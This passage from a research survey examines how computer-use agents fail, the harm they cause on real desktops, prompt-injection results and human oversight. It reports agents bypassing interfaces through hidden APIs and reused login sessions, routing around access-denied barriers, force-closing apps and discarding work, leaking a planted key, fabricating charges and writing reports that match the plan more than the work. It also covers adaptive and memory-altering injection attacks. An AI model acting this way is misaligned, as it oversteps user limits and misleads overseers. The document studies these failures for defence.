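| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 42.6% | 40.7% |

MiniMax M3 had by far the most churn and the most zeros, but among the other three models, the one with the most churn had the fewest zeros. The association between churn and zeros therefore depends largely on one weak model. "Churn" includes repeated searches and retries as well as changes of style. An agent can combine the two channels deliberately without churning, as Sonnet 4.6 did in 62% of its runs.

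Even a clear association wouldn't show that switching causes failure. A model too weak to do a task may try one approach after another because nothing works. Hard tasks could likewise cause both the switching and the zero score. One run per model also doesn't show how much a model's style or result would vary on a second attempt. The paper treats these profiles as descriptive. A proper test would run the same model many times on each task and forbid switching in a randomly chosen subset of the runs.

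### Errors that stay hidden until the end

Many mistakes, such as entering a hotel's undiscounted price, leave the screen looking normal. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 619 failed runs by six models on long tasks, most of which involved several applications. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could use both the GUI and a command line.

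Misperceived information caused 36.1% of the failures, bad decisions about when to stop caused 23.5%, and planning errors caused 21.2%. Only 19.1% came from execution errors such as a misplaced click or a typing mistake. Errors spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and made up charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post.

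Hu and colleagues then restored each faulty state and let the same model continue. Opus 4.8 recovered from 23.7% of its errors and GPT-5.5 from 21.7%. The sample excludes mistakes that an agent corrected on the way to success, so these rates reflect stubborn errors more than errors in general. GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of these tasks from a clean start, leaving only 27 failures to study.

The researchers gave the models hints to find out which part of recovery fails. Without hints, the three strongest models together recovered from 18.0% of the faulty states. The rate rose to 24.3% when the researchers told them that something had gone wrong, and to 36.8% when they also told them where. Finding the source of an error is therefore a major obstacle, but models usually fail to repair the damage even when they know the source.

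When an error had spread from one application to another, unaided agents went back to the first application in only 33% of runs. In the other runs they patched the later output, and none of those runs succeeded. Recovery also fell to zero when an agent took control 25 steps after the mistake, by which point the harness had deleted the screenshot showing the mistake. The deleted screenshot may not fully explain the drop, because there were few such cases for the strongest models and the five extra steps before the agent took control had done further damage.

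Training can reduce some of these failures. Hu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of successful recovery from errors, and its success rate from a clean start rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. The same amount of training on clean demonstrations raised it only to 13.8%. This is better evidence that practicing recovery helps than the effort figures from OSWorld 2.0. However, the model trained on recovery examples still never recovered once it was 20 or more steps past the error.

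### Eight blind users and 1,258 commands

People's own requests are often less precise than the careful instructions in benchmark tasks. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The agent used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and worked with their screen readers. It received screenshots and the accessibility tree and operated controls through Windows' accessibility interface, but it had no shell.

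The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs. Many were short, such as changing a font or inserting a table. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of them and partly completed another 34.3%. In the partly completed runs, it finished an average of 68.3% of the required steps before failing. Four other models later attempted the same commands and scored between 37.9% and 48.5%.

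Finding the right control was a bigger problem here than in the long benchmark tasks. Of the 597 failed runs, 24.6% included an action that didn't fit the screen, such as a click on a control that didn't exist. In 21.4%, the agent failed to find an option behind another menu or dialog. For example, it could set Word's margins to "narrow" but not to custom values, which require a separate dialog. In one run, it told the user that Word had no such option. A sighted user could see from the menu that this was wrong, but a blind user would have to search for the option with a screen reader.

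In 17.1% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent used a procedure that the model had apparently memorized from elsewhere, such as steps for Word that don't work in OneNote. Agents also missed parts of simple requests. When asked for Arial at size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. When asked to save a document as a PDF, it chose the format but never pressed the final Save button. A run could fall into several of these categories, so the percentages don't add up to 100%.

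The overall success rate is hard to generalise because there were only eight participants, and they chose what to try. Some avoided banking and passwords, and some stopped trying kinds of task that had already failed, so the rate may overstate how often the agent would succeed at everything they wanted to delegate. It probably understates how well current models would do, since they are much better at operating a screen. Participants also wanted more of a say during the task. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

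### Which failures does code remove?

A script could have handled several of those commands. Setting custom margins or inserting a table with 15 rows and columns takes only a few lines of code, and the agent wouldn't have to find a hidden menu. But it would still have to remember the font size and judge whether the task is finished.

The OSWorld 2.0 runs suggest the same distinction. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and used the GUI substantially in only 26.9% of its runs, compared with 80.6% for Opus 4.7. The table shows how often each problem appeared.

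| Problem | GPT-5.5 (mostly code) | Claude Opus 4.7 (more GUI) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or couldn't reliably use the screen | 20.4% | 46.3% |
| Repeated attempts without progress | 56.5% | 90.7% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% |
| Lost sight of the goal or a constraint | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Final result didn't match the requirements exactly | 85.2% | 84.3% |

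The first three problems were much rarer in the runs that relied on code, while the last three were about equally common in both groups. The comparison uses different models with one run each, so it can't isolate the effect of code. GPT-5.5 also labeled the runs, including its own, although people checked the labels. Code could still plausibly explain the pattern, because a script avoids many clicks but can carry out a plan based on a misread requirement just as easily as clicks can. StateAct's developers likewise attributed 38 of their code-first system's 79 imperfect runs to reasoning errors.

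Agents that can only write code fail some tasks that they could solve only by seeing the screen. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software engineering tasks with a visual component, first with code alone and then with screenshots and mouse actions as well. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate over four domains rose from about 11% to 59.9%. In two of the domains, it solved no tasks with code alone, but solved 80% and 55% when it could also see and operate the application. Those zeros suggest that many of the tasks were designed to require the screen, so the gain would be smaller in ordinary office work.

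The extra channel didn't help every model in every domain. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 8.3% to zero in one domain and from 6.9% to 3.4% in another. These drops may amount to only a few tasks, but they fit the earlier evidence that some models handle a newly added tool badly.

### Which failures have shrunk?

The strongest models now make far fewer mistakes with the mouse. In the step-by-step evaluation of *OSWorld-Pro*, 74.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's drags and pointer movements made progress, up from 41.0% for Opus 4.7, and 92.5% of its clicks were useful, up from 86.3%. Hu and colleagues found that execution slips accounted for 9.7% of the faulty states they collected from their three strongest models, compared with 20.1% for the other three.

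The best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 has risen considerably since June, so some long-task failures must have become less common too, but the scores don't show which ones. Newer models can still waste effort. *OSWorld-Pro* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

Understanding what the user means remains difficult for agents. *EgoUseBench* (November 2026) tests them on websites with requests that may refer to a first-person view and may change during the task. It analyses 604 failed runs by four models, including OpenAI's Terra and a DeepSeek model. In the ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures occurred because the agent did not match the user's description or picture to a suitable item on the website.

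When requests could change during the run, Terra and DeepSeek most often failed by pursuing the wrong target, which accounted for 45.7% of their failures. They settled on an item before it was clear which one the user meant, or kept working towards the old target after the request had changed. Some agents found the correct replacement but left the old item selected. In the main tests, 14.6% of the updates arrived when the website already met the original request, so the agent had to change work that had been correct.

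## What harm can an agent do on a real desktop?

An agent that fails at the expense report usually files a wrong claim or none at all, but it can also do harm beyond the claim. It may carelessly delete the employee's receipts while tidying a folder. The user may ask it for something harmful, such as forged receipts. Or an outsider may plant text in an email or on a web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction (prompt injection). OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark that runs on the OSWorld desktop, tested all three risks. Newer tests use longer tasks, requests that look innocent, and attackers who revise their text when it fails.

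### Side effects that don't lower the score

*OSWORLD 2.0* has separate safety checks for some of its tasks, which test for side effects such as a leaked password, a damaged document, a full disk or a weakened security setting. The checks don't affect the task score, so an agent can get full marks and still fail them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 exposed an API key, a password that lets a program use an online service, while finishing a machine-learning project and uploading it to GitLab, a code-sharing site. The key was a fake that testers had planted. Early on, the agent printed a file of credentials and dismissed them as "not relevant". Twenty steps later it read a script that contained the key, but only to work out how the project ran. At step 391 it saw the script in the online repository and took this as a sign of success. If the key had been real, anyone who could read the repository could have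 used the owner's account.

In an audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB of free space. It downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and the disk filled up.

GPT-5.5 was adding an animated logo to a LibreOffice presentation when its automation became unstable. It ran a command five times that kills every LibreOffice window. LibreOffice then offered to recover the presentation, but the agent clicked Discard and clicked through the warning. On an employee's own computer, the same command could have closed an unrelated, unsaved spreadsheet.

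### When is it wrong to go around the interface?

The team also examined 216 runs, 108 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for signs that the agents had forced their way past obstacles. The agents extracted hidden application data in about 14% of the runs and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. A run can appear in several rows of the table.

| Runs in which the agent... | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
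|---|---|---|
| Read hidden browser data | 14 | 14 |
| Read an application's internal database | 2 | 0 |
| Made system-level changes | 6 | 35 |
| Force-closed applications | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a website's hidden programming interface | 6 | 3 |
| Reused the user's login session for its own requests | 7 | 5 |
| Bypassed the interface in any of the last five ways | 27 | 45 |

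Opus 4.7 did more of its work through the GUI but also bypassed it more often, mainly by changing the system. Preferring to click evidently doesn't keep an agent within the GUI if it also has a terminal.

In the hotel task with the drifting advertisement, GPT-5.5 had to select a suite and stop before the user entered personal details. The agent read the website's code, found the internal requests that the page sends to its server, and sent them itself using the browser's login session. It then built the address of the checkout page itself and got full marks. The team considers this a violation because the user had left the personal details for later, and the agent bypassed the visible controls that reflected this limit. The agent did reach the page the user wanted, and it didn't pay for anything. But it couldn't rule out that the buttons it skipped would have shown a condition, such as that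 the user can't cancel the booking.

The 33% therefore doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. The count of hidden-data extraction includes reading an application's database, which StateAct's main agent does by design. Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends largely on which of the interface's steps it skips. If a script reads the receipts, the employee only misses seeing them on screen. If the agent sends her claim straight to the company's server, it may skip a warning about a duplicate or a declaration that she has to accept. Killing an application skips the prompt to save.

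The harm an action can do also depends on the machine. Installing a program is harmless in a virtual machine that the tester will delete, but it may break company rules on a work laptop. An employee who logs in there so that the agent can fill in a form probably doesn't mean to approve every request that the server would accept from her account.

### Newer models are more careful

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test for this kind of behaviour in more recent models. In the test, the model has just hit a barrier while working, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the external safeguards that might have blocked the attempts. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra's lower rate can't come from practice on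 the same cases.

A second evaluation covers computer and browser work in email, messaging, project management and sales applications. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task has a safe solution.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
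| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The rate for transactions is higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated it only for tasks where a transaction was possible. With instructions about when to ask the user first, the overall rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. The tasks were full of traps, so ordinary office work should produce fewer such outcomes. The improvement between the two models is large, but OpenAI tested its own products, and the results don't separate clicking from code.

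### Harmful requests and innocent ones that end badly

Researchers testing how an agent responds to a harmful request have to check its actions as well as its answer, since it could send a fraudulent message and then apologise. OpenAI judges both, using difficult examples from real use. It reports that Astra handles harmful agentic requests, including requests for help with fraud or planning violence, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

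Anthropic's models have changed less in this respect. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It also found that the earlier Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety. Each company compared its models with its own earlier ones, so we can't tell from these results whose agents refuse more reliably.

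An agent that refuses harmful requests can still cause harm when the request is innocent. An employee might ask it to send everything in a folder to the travel office, forgetting that the folder also contains a colleague's medical bill. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a benchmark of such cases on the OSWorld desktop. All of its instructions are harmless, and the danger becomes apparent only while the agent is working. An action counts as harmful if it breaks typical usage policies or compromises security, privacy or data, a definition taken from OS-Harm. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the task despite the harm.

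This work is closely related to research from 2025 on "blind goal-directedness", the tendency of agents to pursue a goal without considering whether it is safe or makes sense. Researchers can now partly automate the search for examples. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a language model proposes a harmful side effect that could plausibly follow from an ordinary instruction. The model gets a score from 0 to 100 for each proposal and uses the earlier scores to improve the next one. This is a good way to find weaknesses before users do, but because the search looks for bad cases, an agent's failure rate on them would be a poor estimate of its failure rate in normal use.

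Splitting a task among workers could make harmful requests harder to recognise. A worker that receives only the instruction "copy this logo onto the invoice" can't detect that the whole job is a forgery. This is an inference from how the systems work, and none of these tests measured it.

### Text that an agent takes for an instruction

A model receives the user's request and the contents of web pages in the same context, and it has to determine which text to follow. If a hotel's email includes a line addressed to AI assistants, the agent should treat that line as part of the email, not as a request from the user.

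*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in coding, tool-use and computer-use settings. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and met conditions for concealing it. Of more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%, and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. How well a model resisted depended more on its family and training than on its general ability.

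These rates are for single attempts, and an attacker who can keep revising the text succeeds far more often. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests seven models on 1,024 web tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts adapted to the model. The attacker's goal is either just to change the agent's answer or to make the agent change something in an application.

| Model | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change an application |
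|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

Fixed attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, but adapted attacks succeeded against it about twice as often as against Sonnet 5. A low score on a fixed list of attacks can therefore be misleading. However, the adapted attacks rely on a checker that confirms when an attempt has worked, and someone who plants text in an email may never find out whether it did. The results for application changes are the most relevant to a desktop agent, and in those the stronger models resisted attacks much better.

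Attacks also work better when they stay close to the user's task. If the agent is preparing an expense report, a false "corrected total" in a hotel email fits the task better than an instruction to send passwords to a stranger. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on agents that call software tools instead of operating a desktop. On one of its two benchmarks, attacks with an unrelated goal succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.3% of cases within three attempts, while attacks that steered it to a wrong result close to the user's goal succeeded in 32.4%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 1.5% and 7.5%. When the attack's goal was close to the user's but harmful, not just incorrect, success fell to 5.7% for Sol and 2.8% for Opus 5.

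The RedTeamCUA framework (2025) tests injections that involve both websites and the operating system. *Conartist* (2026) uses it for attacks that take several steps and adapt to the agent. One earlier method in its comparison splits the attacker's goal into parts that each look harmless. The paper also includes 576 attacks on OpenClaw, with goals such as stealing data, running unauthorised code and altering the agent's long-term memory. An altered memory could affect tasks the agent does long after closing the hostile page.

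The newest models resist known attacks much better than their predecessors. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attackers, has a benchmark that mixes coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5, the figure is 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The companies reported these results separately and may have used different safeguards or versions of the benchmark, so comparing Astra with Opus 5 is less reliable than comparing each model with its predecessor.

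The Decoder also reports a result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5: no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios are a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with this result, since

$$(1 - 0.023)^{129} \approx 0.05.$$

Attackers would concentrate on whatever the test left out. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures for Opus 5 don't describe its current best model.

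### How far each channel reaches

An agent with a shell seems able to do more damage than one that only clicks. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at that speed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. If a program empties a junction without recognising the link, it can delete the files in the folder it points to.

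Agents' mistakes also affect people who aren't developers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. The same site's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server. These incidents show that serious losses happen outside the laboratory, but not how common they are, because news outlets don't report on agents that delete nothing.

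A click can have a large effect too. An agent that selects a folder and presses Delete can remove thousands of files in one step, and a single click can send an email to the whole company. But a desktop usually moves deleted files to a recycle bin and may ask for confirmation, while a typed delete command often does neither. A script can also repeat a mistake in many folders before anyone sees a new screenshot. These are good reasons to expect worse accidents from code, but none of the tests described here compares how much damage clicks and code do with the same model and task.

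For prompt injection, however, the closest measurement found the GUI system more vulnerable than the coding environment. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In a GUI system without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

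This doesn't prove that screenshots make a model easier to fool. The coding environment was restricted, and the two settings probably differed in their tasks and in where the hostile text could appear. An agent that browses the open web sees more text from strangers than one that edits a company's own code, whether it clicks or writes code. A fair test would give the same model the same hostile text in a screenshot and in a file.

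The two channels also expose an agent to different text. If a PDF receipt contains white writing on a white background, an agent that looks at a screenshot won't see it, but a script that extracts the text will pass it to the model. A plain text extractor misses instructions inside a photograph, but a model that views the image can read them. A hybrid agent is exposed to both kinds of text and can act through either channel on what it reads, so a line on a web page could lead it to run a command that reaches files the browser can't open.

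Having a worker without a shell read web pages would limit what that worker can do directly. But if the worker repeats a hostile instruction from a page as a finding in its report, the orchestrator may trust the instruction more than if it had read the page itself, and pass it to a programmer agent that has a shell.

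## How can people and programs check the work?

Current products give the employee some control before, during and after a task. She can limit what the agent may use before it starts, approve certain actions, watch it work and inspect the result. If something has gone wrong, she can read the logs and try to undo the damage. The best evidence on how well these checks work is about the final inspection, where people and automatic checkers both miss many wrong results that look complete.

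### Permissions and isolated machines

Claude asks the user for permission before it uses each application on their computer. In Claude Code, the permission prompt lists the apps Claude would control, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and how many other apps Claude will hide while it works. Investment and cryptocurrency apps are off-limits by default, and the user can add others to a blocklist.

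This permission covers a whole application, so an agent allowed to open the mail program to fetch receipts may also be able to send messages from it. The agent's actions in one application can also affect others. Anthropic warns that a link Claude clicks in an email might open in Chrome, even if the user never let Claude use Chrome.

Code has separate limits. OpenAI describes two for the commands that Codex runs. The operating system enforces a sandbox that restricts where commands can write and whether they can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when Codex has to ask the user. The sandbox still works if the model doesn't follow its instructions, but it doesn't cover clicks in ordinary applications. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. A hybrid agent on someone's own desktop can therefore be more tightly restricted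 when it runs scripts than when it clicks.

An agent could get around the limits on code by opening a terminal window and typing commands into it. OpenAI prevents this by not letting Codex operate terminal apps through the GUI. Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security prompts.

A separate machine gives stronger protection. Google and Anthropic advise developers to run agents in a virtual machine or a container (a lighter form of isolation) and to restrict which websites the agents can visit. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a similar Windows feature, then in preview, that gives each agent its own account and desktop. The agent can ask for access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads.

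Isolating the agent protects the rest of the computer more than the task itself. The agent still needs the receipts and the employee's login to the expense site, so it can submit a wrong claim from a virtual machine as easily as from her laptop. The guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft don't report how much harm these limits prevent.

### Confirmation before the action

Under Google's sample instructions, the agent does all the preparation and then asks for confirmation just before the final, irreversible click. On the expense page, it would fill in the fields, attach the receipts and stop before pressing Submit. The employee could then correct the form while it is still a draft. Google's safety system can also mark a proposed action as needing confirmation or as blocked, but the developer's software has to act on that decision.

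It matters when an agent asks the user for approval and what it asks them to approve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking after an irreversible action notifies the user but gives them no control, and that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. The plan "read the receipts, fill in the form, submit" is the same whether the agent enters 412 euros for the hotel or the correct 380.

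Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser agent. In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In the automatic mode, now the default in the Cowork side panel, a safety check reviews each action and blocks it or consults the user if necessary. In the third mode, Claude acts without asking and without the safety check. According to the guide, Claude is never allowed to make purchases or permanently delete files, and it always needs permission to enter potentially sensitive information on a website. The permission rule is hard to reconcile with the third mode, in which Claude never asks.

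People have limited attention, so asking them to approve every action may not be the safest design. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, one that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. The second can be less safe because its routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. People also disagree about which actions are dangerous. When reviewers labelled 125 actions as risky or not, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

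Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted without a prompt, in some cases because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Because all the reports describe problems, we can't use them to estimate how often prompts prevent one.

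A person can probably judge a request to click Submit, with the completed form on the screen, more easily than a request to run a script. But steps that look harmless individually can still cause harm together. For example, an agent might copy a colleague's medical bill into a folder and later ask to send that folder to the travel office. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the requested action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

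Agents would prompt people far less often if they asked only before actions that are hard to undo. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. Of 355,942 tool calls, 1,148 (about one for every five sessions) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The number of necessary prompts would be higher, because the pattern would miss a deletion hidden inside a script and desktop work includes other irreversible actions, such as sending email.

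### Watching and taking over

Both OpenAI and Anthropic let the user stop the agent at any time, and OpenAI advises cancelling the task if Codex starts working in the wrong window. But their products also make it easy to leave the agent unwatched. On recent Macs, Claude works in background windows while the user does something else. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports that users can send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate apps while the screen is off.

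A person watching an agent should be able to stop mistakes more easily when it clicks than when it runs code, though this is an inference from the designs and not a measured difference. A GUI-only agent usually pauses for a few seconds between turns, so someone watching might notice that the wrong folder is selected before the agent presses Delete. A script can finish before anyone has read it. In one reported incident, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700 files.

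*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems of various kinds, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Hybrid Computer Use with GPT-6 Astra averaged 85 steps per desktop task in OSWorld 2.0, so a person who stepped in every ten steps would interrupt an average task about eight times.

People who are more involved don't necessarily correct more errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, in which the strategy affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than how well they corrected them. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that besides monitoring agents live, developers set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent and review its work afterwards.

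### What a reviewer sees

The design of the agent affects what the employee can inspect when she comes back to a finished task.

| Record | What it shows well | What it can hide | In the expense task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots from a GUI-only agent | The forms and messages that a person would have seen | Formulas, hidden rows and anything off the screen | She sees 412 in the "Amount" box, but has to find the picture of the hotel bill to compare it |
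| Scripts and their output | The exact operations on files | Their meaning, for anyone who can't read code, and how the result looks | The code takes the first amount after the word "Total", which a programmer might question |
| An orchestrator's summary | The outcome in a few lines | Most of what the workers did and saw | "Five receipts read, claim ready" gives her no reason to suspect an error |

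This comparison is also based on reasoning rather than a direct test. A proper test would give reviewers the same faulty claim with each kind of record and count how many found the error.

A hybrid agent leaves different kinds of records, and a reviewer may look at only one. OpenAI notes that changes Codex makes through desktop apps may not appear in its review pane until they are saved to disk and tracked by the project. A developer who reads only the list of file changes could miss a setting the agent changed by clicking.

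Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much coding agents' final reports leave out by comparing them with logs of the agents' tool calls. Reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more and the work less.

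The one-in-eleven figure reflects the reports' length more than their honesty. Sessions averaged about 65 tool calls, and reports made about four claims, each of which could match only one call. Even an excellent short report would have left out most of the log, and most readers don't need to know about every file the agent opened. The study doesn't cover orchestrators, but their users may be further removed from the work, since an orchestrator writes its report partly from its workers' summaries.

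### How well people notice errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve people each. The agent, Magentic-UI, could use a browser, code and files. It showed its plan, individual actions, summaries and screenshots, and the user could approve consequential actions or take over.

In the initial study, participants supervised three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent guessed the youth price in six runs, and only three of the six participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official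 website but decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong results as wrong. With a text summary linked to evidence, they recognized 52%, and with a list of requirements and assumptions, 65%. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

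In the last study, a new interface based on these findings helped people find errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface. The participants in the first two studies were employees of a large technology company who knew about agents, so other users might do worse. The samples are small, and the second study used answers from GPT-4o, an old model. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but that may make the remaining ones harder to spot.

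*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same overconfidence in 36 people doing programming tasks. The agent's output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants often missed the silent defects while being highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal the problem or misread evidence that did. For the expense report, a general check such as confirming that the spreadsheet has five rows would miss the error, but comparing the hotel row with the hotel bill would reveal it.

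Agents with similar success rates can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other.

### StateAct's independent final check

A program can inspect the result before the user does. In StateAct, whose main agent works mostly through code, a separate checking agent starts when the main agent declares the task finished. The checking agent receives only the user's original instruction and access to the machine, where it can run commands and read files and web pages but can't edit anything. It doesn't see the main agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping, so a confident but false account can't mislead it.

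The checking agent has to find the requested result itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the main agent created. In one task, the main agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloads folder had a complete copy of the events, but the checking agent looked in the calendar's own storage and found only eight. When the checking agent finds a problem like this, it sends the main agent back to fix it.

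Yang and colleagues compared its final verdicts with the benchmark's grades for all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

| Final verdict | Successful tasks | Imperfect tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 28 | 68 | 96 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Never reached the check | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The check approved 28 of the 29 successful tasks, but also 68 of the 76 imperfect ones that reached it. A rejection is informative, since eight of nine were right. An approval adds little information, because 29.2% of approved tasks were fully correct (28 of 96), compared with 27.6% of all tasks that reached the check (29 of 105).

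These figures somewhat understate the check's value, because "imperfect" includes tasks that failed only one of many conditions, and the verdicts were recorded after any repairs. The check sent back 28 tasks at least once, and six of those ended in full success. This is consistent with the small, statistically uncertain gain StateAct showed with the check on.

The checking agent is good at finding structural faults, such as a missing file, an unsaved change or a result in the wrong place, because it can compare the instruction with what is on the disk. It is worse at finding wrong values. Suppose the main agent took 412 euros from the hotel bill and overlooked the discount. The checking agent opens the same PDF, finds the same "Total" and accepts the 412 in the spreadsheet. It doesn't rely on the main agent's account of the work, but it reads the source in the same way. A checker that uses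 a different model might notice the discount, or it might make the same mistake.

It does sometimes catch a wrong value. In one successful task, it worked out the status of each of 40 sales contacts again and found that one status came from an outdated record. The main agent then found a newer email and corrected the entry.

### Checks written for a particular task

OpenComputer, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues, checks work with scripts that already contain the conditions for success. Each application has a set of inspection commands, about 18 on average, and each task has about seven checks that use them. If the right total is 380, the script checks for 380 without interpreting the hotel bill.

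These scripts matched human judgments on 113 of 120 runs. StateAct's check matched the benchmark's grades on 36 of the 105 tasks it evaluated. The tasks and standards of comparison differ, but the gap is so large that access to the expected answer probably explains much of it.

Such scripts take work to write, and they contain errors. Wei and colleagues tested theirs on 450 simple tasks and found errors in the checks for 76. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of these. On the sample that people had judged, the repairs raised the scripts' agreement with those judgments from 85.2% to 94.1%.

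The employee can't write a program that tests for the correct total, because finding that total is part of the agent's task. Her company could still write rules that apply to every claim. The lines must add up to the total, each line needs a receipt, and each amount must match a charge on the company card. The last rule would flag the 412 euros if the hotel had charged 380, because the card statement is a separate source. Such rules make sense for a form that hundreds of employees submit every month, but probably not for a task that someone does once.

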